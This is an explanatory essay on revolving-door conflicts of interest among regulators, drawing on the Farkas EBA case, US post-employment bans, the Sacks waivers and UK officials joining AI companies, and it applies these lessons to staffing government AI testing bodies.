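The European Banking Authority (EBA), an agency of the European Union, writes detailed banking rules and coordinates tests of whether banks could survive a crisis. Adam Farkas was its executive director from 2011. On 18 April 2019 a recruitment firm contacted him about becoming chief executive of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which represents large banks and lobbies the EBA. He had interviews in May, June and July, and AFME offered him the job on 29 July.

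Farkas told the EBA's chairperson about the contact on 1 August, 105 days after it began. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, he kept all his duties during that time. He worked on how Europe would implement the next set of Basel standards, which mattered to AFME's members. In July he also agreed to circulate AFME's position papers inside the EBA, though the EBA said no further emails followed.

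The EBA allowed the move with conditions. For two years after joining AFME, Farkas could not lobby the EBA's staff or contact them professionally. For 18 months, he could not help AFME on subjects he had handled in his last three years at the EBA. He stopped working on policy on 26 August, after a three-week holiday, but could still see confidential information until 23 September, more than seven weeks after announcing his plans.

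Change Finance, a coalition of campaign groups, complained to the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly. In May 2020 she found that the EBA had committed maladministration twice, by not forbidding the move and by not immediately cutting off Farkas's access to confidential information. The EBA had argued that it must respect his right to work. O'Reilly replied that a ban would have been proportionate, and that no move would justify one if this move didn't.

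Her main objection was that the EBA could check whether Farkas came to its meetings but not whether he was advising AFME's staff on what to say there. Even if he tried to keep the EBA's secrets, he couldn't forget them, and they might influence his decisions.

The Farkas case is evidence of a serious conflict of interest and of an agency slow to deal with it. It doesn't establish regulatory capture, because O'Reilly did not find that he had favoured banks while at the EBA. She couldn't reverse the move because he had already started the job.

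The case changed the EBA's rules. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 2168/2019/KR* closed it in November 2020, after the EBA adopted two policies. Staff should now tell their manager when they are negotiating for a job that could appear to affect their independence. If the new job is in finance outside the public sector, the EBA normally suspends their access to confidential information while it assesses the conflict. The EBA also set out when it is likely to restrict or forbid a move, and its job advertisements summarise the restrictions.

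The EBA later used its power to forbid Farkas from becoming a non-executive director of a lobby group for the British financial industry. The Parliament Magazine's *European Ombudsman urges EU institutions to take tougher stance* (2020) also describes a two-year cooling-off period, until February 2022, for European Commission meetings with him as AFME's chief executive.

Change Finance saw progress but worried that the EBA might still put an individual's right to work ahead of a ban. Another weakness is that the EBA can act only once it knows about job negotiations, and employees who expect to lose access may delay reporting them. If Farkas had reported his first interview with AFME in May, the new policy could have kept him away from AFME's business for about three months longer.

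### Loyalty to a state, an industry or a profession

An international official may be loyal to her home state, to an industry or to her profession, and a safeguard against one of these loyalties may not protect against the others. Putting Farkas on an international salary didn't keep him from joining a lobby. A ban on industry jobs would not have kept American intelligence out of UNSCOM. Neither measure would have changed the minds of Basel policymakers who sincerely believed that banks understood risk best.

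| Loyalty | Safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Home state | The organisation pays its own staff; a ban on outside instructions; teams of mixed nationality | Staff may need a government job later; powerful states can remove the head |
| Industry | Recusal; disclosure of financial interests; prompt loss of access; bans on certain jobs | Staff may hide negotiations; advice to a new employer is hard to detect |
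| Profession | Staff from several disciplines; published reasons; review by critics with different training | Outsiders may lack the knowledge or access to challenge the experts |

Tenure limits do not fit neatly into any row. They give an inspector less time to grow close to the people she inspects, but make her more dependent on a government or company for her next job. They hardly affect professional loyalty, because a chemist's replacement is usually another chemist.

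Professional loyalty is also the hardest to regulate, since it is often what makes an inspector good at the job. A chemist may refuse to falsify a sample because other chemists would despise her for it. This loyalty becomes a problem when the whole profession makes the same mistake. A rule can't forbid officials to agree, but an organisation can require them to publish their reasoning and ask people from another field to criticise it.

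### The EU AI Office and the network of testing institutes

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, applies the EU's AI Act to developers of general-purpose models. It is part of the Commission and, unlike the British and American testing bodies, has legal powers behind it. The Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer, evaluate its models and, since August 2026, fine it.

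The office employs both Commission officials and outside specialists. In its first recruitment round, in 2024, it advertised for technology specialists as contract agents, who can usually stay for no more than six years. Many of them will therefore have to find another job afterwards, as OPCW inspectors do. Like other Commission departments, the office can also take national experts on secondment.

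The AI Office's own employees are subject to the same EU staff rules as Farkas was. They may not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. They must tell the Commission if they want to take a job within two years of leaving, and the Commission can forbid the job or attach conditions if it is related to their recent work and could conflict with the institution's interests. These rules guard against loyalty to an industry. The staff rules also guard against loyalty to a home state by forbidding employees to take instructions from any government, although an expert on secondment still has a national employer to return to.

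The staff rules gave the EBA the power to block Farkas's move, but it chose not to. O'Reilly urged other EU bodies to draw on the EBA's later safeguards. There appears to be no published equivalent for the AI Office, such as criteria for when its model evaluators may join a developer, or a rule that suspends their access as soon as they start negotiating with one.

A scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office and can alert it to dangerous models. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any AI provider, forbids them to take instructions, and makes their declarations of interests public. Experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must also be independent of providers. These rules guard against influence from states and industry more fully than the rules for most AI evaluators do. They don't prevent panel members from sharing a professional blind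 spot, especially if most of them learned to test models in the same few places.

The international network of testing institutes appears to have published no comparable conflict-of-interest code. When it met in San Francisco in November 2024, its first members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Each member sends its own staff to meetings and joint tests, and the network does not recruit separate inspectors.

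Members' own rules may cover testers' shares in a developer or their next jobs, but testers still work for their home governments. The network can partly compensate for this by having several countries test the same model. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. If the American team had been lenient with an American company, the other two teams could have noticed.

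Repeated tests help much less if all the teams think alike. A network exists partly to agree on common methods, which make results easier to compare but also mean that every member could miss the same danger. The institutes could reserve part of each joint exercise for a team that chooses its own methods and hasn't seen the others' plans.

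## Rules on changing jobs and what they achieve

The European Banking Authority let Adam Farkas join a bank lobby on condition that he had no professional contact with the authority's staff for two years. Governments can also limit conflicts of interest in several other ways when people change jobs.

| Tool | What it should prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Favours to a likely employer; use of fresh secrets | Jobs worth waiting for |
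| Ban on contact | Selling access to old colleagues | Advice to the new employer's staff |
| Recusal | Deciding a matter in which one has a stake | Influence over which matters come up |
| Sale of shares | Profiting from one's own decisions | Hope of a job; loyalty to old colleagues |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | Known interests that nobody acts on |
| Limits on secondment | Companies placing their staff in government | Placements through a nonprofit that a company or investor funds |
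| Higher public pay | The financial pull of the next job | Friendship, status and the very highest salaries |

Cooling-off periods and higher public pay both narrow the gap between what an official earns now and what she could earn next. In the first invented example, a private job was worth $400,000 more to the official than her public one, and she was lenient because the gap was above about $333,000. If the $400,000 is $100,000 a year for four years, keeping her out of the job for one year would cut the gap to $300,000, and she would be strict. A ban on contact would let her start at once, and if it made the job worth only $20,000 less to her, she would still be lenient.

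The government could also make her strict by paying her a little over $67,000 more across the four years, or by raising the chance of catching her from 2 per cent to just over 2.4 per cent. The cheapest option may well be to raise that chance by repeating a few more of her tests. This also preserves her reason to show employers how skilled she is, which a ban on soon taking a private job would weaken.

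### American bans on contact

American law mostly limits whom former officials may contact and leaves them free to choose their employer. Section 207 of the federal criminal code bans them for life from representing others before the government on specific matters they personally handled (PolicyRisk, *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions*, 2026). For a year after leaving, senior staff also may not lobby their old agency on any matter. Employees generally count as senior if their basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021.

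*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) illustrates the one-year ban with a senior lawyer who leaves the SEC for a firm that defends clients against it. She can't write to SEC staff or attend meetings with them, but she can tell her new colleagues what to say at those meetings and discuss SEC business with members of Congress. A former head of the American AI testing centre who joined a developer could likewise help its engineers prepare for the centre's tests, as long as she revealed no secrets.

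The salary threshold let the three economists test whether officials care about their next job while still in government, because those who do should try to keep their pay just below it. In federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021, staff at 33 agencies clustered below the threshold. About 49 per cent of the staff at those agencies appeared to be holding their pay down, at an average cost of $6,400.

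The SEC provides the best check on this explanation. Its staff were exempt from the one-year ban because the agency had argued that it would make recruiting too hard. POGO's *SEC Finally Finalizes Revolving Door Rule* reports that the exemption ended in April 2014. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after that change. The ban also seems to have made SEC lawyers above the threshold bring more cases, but the SEC got a new chair in 2013, and any push for tougher enforcement may have reached senior lawyers first.

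Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that a two-year ban would reduce leniency across the government by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. These effects are small partly because staff can avoid the ban by staying under the threshold. The estimates also differ between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarises a draft from six months earlier, puts the fall in leniency from doubling the restrictions at 2 per cent and counts 13 affected agencies instead of 33, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

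Congressional staff avoid a similar ban in the same way. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Sorting for K Street* found that staff who kept their earnings under the cutoff were more likely to become lobbyists, and earned more when they started lobbying. An AI testing body could avoid this problem by applying its rules to everyone who tests a developer's models, whatever their salary.

### Insurance commissioners and electricity regulators

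A ban on later jobs can also help show whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient or companies hire people who were lenient anyway. *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation* (Tenekedjieva, 2021) covers 271 American state insurance commissioners who served between 2000 and 2018. Commissioners decide when to examine an insurer's finances and what the insurer must do afterwards. About 37 per cent later worked in the industry. While in office, those commissioners carried out 9 per cent fewer examinations a year than the others, and their examinations were 7 per cent less likely to make an insurer correct its accounts.

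Twelve states changed their rules on commissioners' later jobs during the period, some more than once. After the rules tightened, commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers more often and required more corrections from large insurers, their most likely employers. A naturally lenient commissioner would have no reason to become stricter because of a law about her next job. However, the law may have changed which commissioners joined the industry, so differences between those commissioners could still explain part of the result.

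Evidence from electricity regulation is weaker. State commissions regulate electricity prices, and a commissioner who hopes to work for a power company might let it charge more. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared prices before and after states restricted officials' later jobs, using data from 1960 to 1996. Industrial customers' prices were 5 to 9 per cent lower in each of the first four years after a law, but the effect then disappeared. Prices for households and commercial customers did not clearly change.

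Even the effect on industrial prices may be smaller than it looks. Industrial prices were already about 3 to 4 per cent lower in the five years before a law, although this could be due to chance. Law and Long think power companies may have found other ways to influence commissioners, or may eventually have had to pass on rising costs. They also suggest that large industrial customers benefited because the laws still let them hire former commissioners. A rule that only covered jobs at AI developers could similarly leave testers open to influence from a developer's investors or customers.

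Job restrictions may also affect how complex officials make bonds and rules. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Brancaccio and Kang, which found that municipal bonds became simpler after states limited the later jobs of officials who help to issue them. This suggests that the banks handling the bonds had lost some influence. It also fits Duchin and Wang's finding that revolving-door agency heads produced more complex rules.

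### The cost in recruits

People who value their freedom to change jobs may avoid government if it restricts them. Law and Long traced 97 electricity commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served about three years less than the others and were about 40 percentage points less likely to move to the private sector. A commissioner who serves longer handles more cases, so such a ban would rule out more of her later work. In an earlier paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), they found that commissioners in states with these laws also had less expertise. The sample was small, and states with and without the laws may have differed in other ways.

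Fisman and colleagues studied a much larger dataset of state legislators between 1968 and 2022. Without a restriction, 6.1 per cent of legislators registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office, and the laws cut that figure by 3.9 percentage points. But the number of new candidates per race also fell by about 15 per cent, with the largest declines among independents and moderates, and more candidates ran unopposed.

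Fisman and colleagues found that restrictions in American states had no clear effect on candidates' education, but a study of Italian local politicians found that restrictions there attracted better-educated people. The types of job restricted may explain the difference. Lobbying firms in American states tend to hire able legislators, while the Italian rules covered posts in state-owned companies and public bodies, which may have appealed to politicians with few other options.

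An AI testing body is closer to the American case, because the engineers it most needs are those developers would pay most. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' estimate of a 0.13 per cent loss covers the whole federal workforce, most of which has no such offers. The average could be that small even if there were a serious loss among a few dozen specialists.

### Selling shares and the Sacks waivers

Section 208 of the same American code bars serving officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Prosecutors relied on the rule on job negotiations in the case of Darleen Druyun and Boeing. The rule doesn't apply to an official who merely hopes for an offer.

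An official with shares in an affected company can sell them or recuse herself. The person who appointed her can also grant her a waiver if her interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her work. The White House gave David Sacks waivers for both of the areas he worked on, cryptocurrency and AI.

Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency holdings, including at least $85 million of his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). Through Craft, he kept hard-to-sell stakes in private cryptocurrency companies. The March 2025 waiver put these stakes at under 3.8 per cent of his investments, as quoted by Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Warren is a Democratic critic of Sacks, but she was citing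 the White House's own memo on these points.

A small percentage of a large fortune can still be a lot of money. If Sacks's investments were worth $500 million (an invented figure), 3.8 per cent of them would be worth $19 million. The public couldn't check the 3.8 per cent figure because his financial disclosure form was confidential.

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes the waiver as covering "particular matters of general applicability". The waiver therefore let Sacks work on rules for the industry, but not on a case about a single company in which he had invested. A favourable rule for the whole industry could still raise the value of all his stakes. The law required the White House to consult the Office of Government Ethics, whose director Trump had fired a month earlier, but left the decision to the White House.

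Axios (2025) reported in June that Sacks was also selling his holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. Michigan Public (2025) reported in December that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a "sham" because they lacked a rigorous, objective analysis of his conflicts.

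The count of 400 probably overstates the problem, since "ties to AI" could describe most young software companies by then. There is no proof that Sacks made any decision to enrich himself. But the procedure was weak because the White House was judging its own adviser and outsiders could not see the figures.

Shares in a private AI company are harder to sell than shares in Meta, which trade on the stock market, because the seller has to find a buyer and often needs the company's permission. A partner in a venture capital firm usually can't withdraw one company's shares from a fund. Employees of a private developer may have to wait until the company arranges a sale. Until then, its shares may be most of what they own, as they were for Daniel Kokotajlo's family when he left OpenAI.

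A waiver test based on the percentage of someone's wealth at stake favours a rich investor over a researcher. Sacks could keep stakes worth under 3.8 per cent of his investments, while a researcher with 80 per cent of her savings in one developer would find it much harder to get a waiver. A testing body could set her a deadline for selling the shares and keep her from working on that company's models until then. This arrangement would be harder to make for the head of the body, as it would have been for Collin Burns.

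### Former British officials at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until October 2025 a British committee reviewed jobs that former ministers and top civil servants wanted to take within two years of leaving office. It could advise against a job or attach conditions. Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, consulted it about becoming a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. As prime minister he had set up the government's AI Safety Institute and hosted an international summit on AI safety, but he had met Anthropic only at a round table with other companies. The committee found no reason to see the job as a reward.

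The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) said that, for two years after leaving office, Sunak should not lobby or contact the British government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on government contracts. He was to advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and only where this didn't conflict with his time as prime minister. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded.

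The committee had already dealt with the case of Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, who took a full-time job in Anthropic's external affairs team. Its *Advice Letter* (2025) barred him from dealing with the government on Anthropic's behalf for two years, unless the government contacted him first. He also could not advise the company on policies he had worked on or seek business from contacts he had made in other governments.

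Anthropic promised that other staff would handle its relations with the government. The conditions therefore stopped both men from selling access directly, but outsiders couldn't check what they told those colleagues. The European Ombudsman raised the same objection in the Farkas case. Most of the conditions ended in July 2026, about nine months after Sunak's letter and 13 months after Booth-Smith's. The ban on using confidential information has no time limit, and Parliament's rules against paid lobbying apply to both men while they are members.

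The committee could not punish anyone who ignored it. Eric Pickles, its chair until March 2025, called the rules "next to useless" in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said that breaches never involved much more than 5 per cent of people and were mostly mistakes such as late forms. However, his committee learned of many breaches from tips, so that figure leaves out private advice that nobody noticed. Pickles thought former ministers mostly complied because they feared bad publicity, especially in their local newspapers.

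Pickles worried more about less prominent officials. Around 40,000 people leave the civil service each year, and the committee reviewed only the most senior. He recalled a former minister who wanted to join a consultancy founded by her old private secretary. The committee asked what conditions the department had placed on the secretary and was told there were none. Pickles offered to have the committee check how departments applied the rules, but ministers refused. A government AI tester would probably be too junior for the committee to review, although she might know far more about a developer's models than a minister would.

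The government closed the committee on 13 October 2025, four days after the date on Sunak's published letter. The prime minister's Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases about former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission took over those about top officials and political advisers. Neither can legally stop someone from taking a job. The government now expects a former minister who seriously breaks the rules to repay any severance money. For a cabinet minister this is about £17,000, which is little compared with the pay for a senior job at an AI company.

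The two-year limit also meant the rules did not apply to George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, when OpenAI hired him in December 2025 to lead its work with national governments. Pickles thought two years was generally enough, but suggested that former prime ministers, chancellors, and foreign and home secretaries might keep their influence for longer. After nine years, Osborne's inside knowledge of government was probably of little use, but his name and contacts could still help OpenAI gain access to foreign governments. A longer ban on contact with the British government would not have prevented this.

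### Matt Clifford and the limits of recusal

Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI action plan and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on ambitious research. The Stack reports that he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to lead its work with governments outside North America. He initially planned to stay at ARIA as well.

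Anthropic said that ARIA's chair would recuse himself from any agency business involving the company. According to *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026), the company said that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to this, and that the agency's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and research spending.

This would have kept Clifford out of a decision on a contract with Anthropic. It would have been less effective for broader decisions that could help Anthropic without naming it, such as how much ARIA should spend on AI safety research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest".

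Clifford resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from its work. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reports that the government asked him to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, while it looked for a replacement. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to know what checks the government had made. An MP's public objection had changed an arrangement that, according to Anthropic, both the agency and the ministry had accepted. There is no evidence that Clifford used his position at ARIA to favour Anthropic.

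### Limits on secondment

A cooling-off period before seconded staff could return to their employer would defeat the purpose of lending them. A government can instead limit who may lend staff, for how long and for what work. The American law that allowed Stanford to lend Rob Reich to the US AI Safety Institute covers universities and nonprofits but not ordinary companies. It limits a posting to two years, with a possible extension of two more.

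Critics of the Horizon fellowships pointed out that an investor in a developer can still fund a nonprofit that pays for people to work in government. A department could reduce this risk by publishing a list of its secondees and the main donors to the organisations that lend them, and by keeping secondees away from matters that affect those organisations or their donors.

### Longer bans, better pay or easier movement

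The Revolving Door Project's *The Revolving Door in Federal Antitrust Enforcement* recommends that the government hire fewer lawyers with deep ties to companies accused of anti-competitive conduct, extend the restrictions on people who leave, and prosecute those who break ethics rules. The insurance study supports tighter limits on powerful officials who can do a future employer a favour.

The evidence for making bans much longer is weaker. Emery and Faccio found no increase in a company's contracts after it hired a former official who had left the agency more than two years earlier, so extending a ban beyond two years might prevent little while still putting off recruits. Long bans can also be cancelled before they expire. President Trump's 2017 ethics pledge barred his appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but he cancelled it on his last day in office in January 2021.

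Higher pay would make developers' offers less attractive without restricting anyone, though it would mostly persuade engineers who already want to do public work. Training officials who have never worked for a developer would give the government experts with no former employer to favour. But training also makes officials more attractive to developers, so they might leave sooner if the government didn't also raise their pay. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that improving how regulatory agencies are run internally might achieve more than changing the length of bans.

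Others think governments should accept more movement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) quotes the legal scholar David Zaring's complaint about fighting the revolving door with "symbolic legislation". The stricter enforcement under revolving-door agency heads supports this view. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang also found that officials who move between government and business tend to come from less affluent backgrounds. A long unpaid wait between jobs would be hardest on people without savings, so a strict ban could leave public posts to the rich.

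Pickles wanted real penalties for serious breaches, but he also called the revolving door "a good idea" and had heard that uncertainty about later restrictions discouraged people in business from joining government. He wanted the government to agree an exit plan with each recruit at the start. In one case, the Treasury moved an official who was leaving for a bank away from market-sensitive work, which allowed a shorter wait before the new job. A testing body could do the same by taking a tester off all the leading developers' models as soon as she began looking for a job at one of them.

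The alternative is to pay people while they wait. Pickles told MPs that this would be too expensive for the whole civil service, but a small testing body might be able to afford it. If ten British testers (an invented number) left for developers each year, and each waited six months on the institute's top advertised salary of about £145,000 a year, their pay would total £725,000, or roughly 1 per cent of the institute's budget. The institute would also lose six months of each tester's work, which might be harder to replace than the money.
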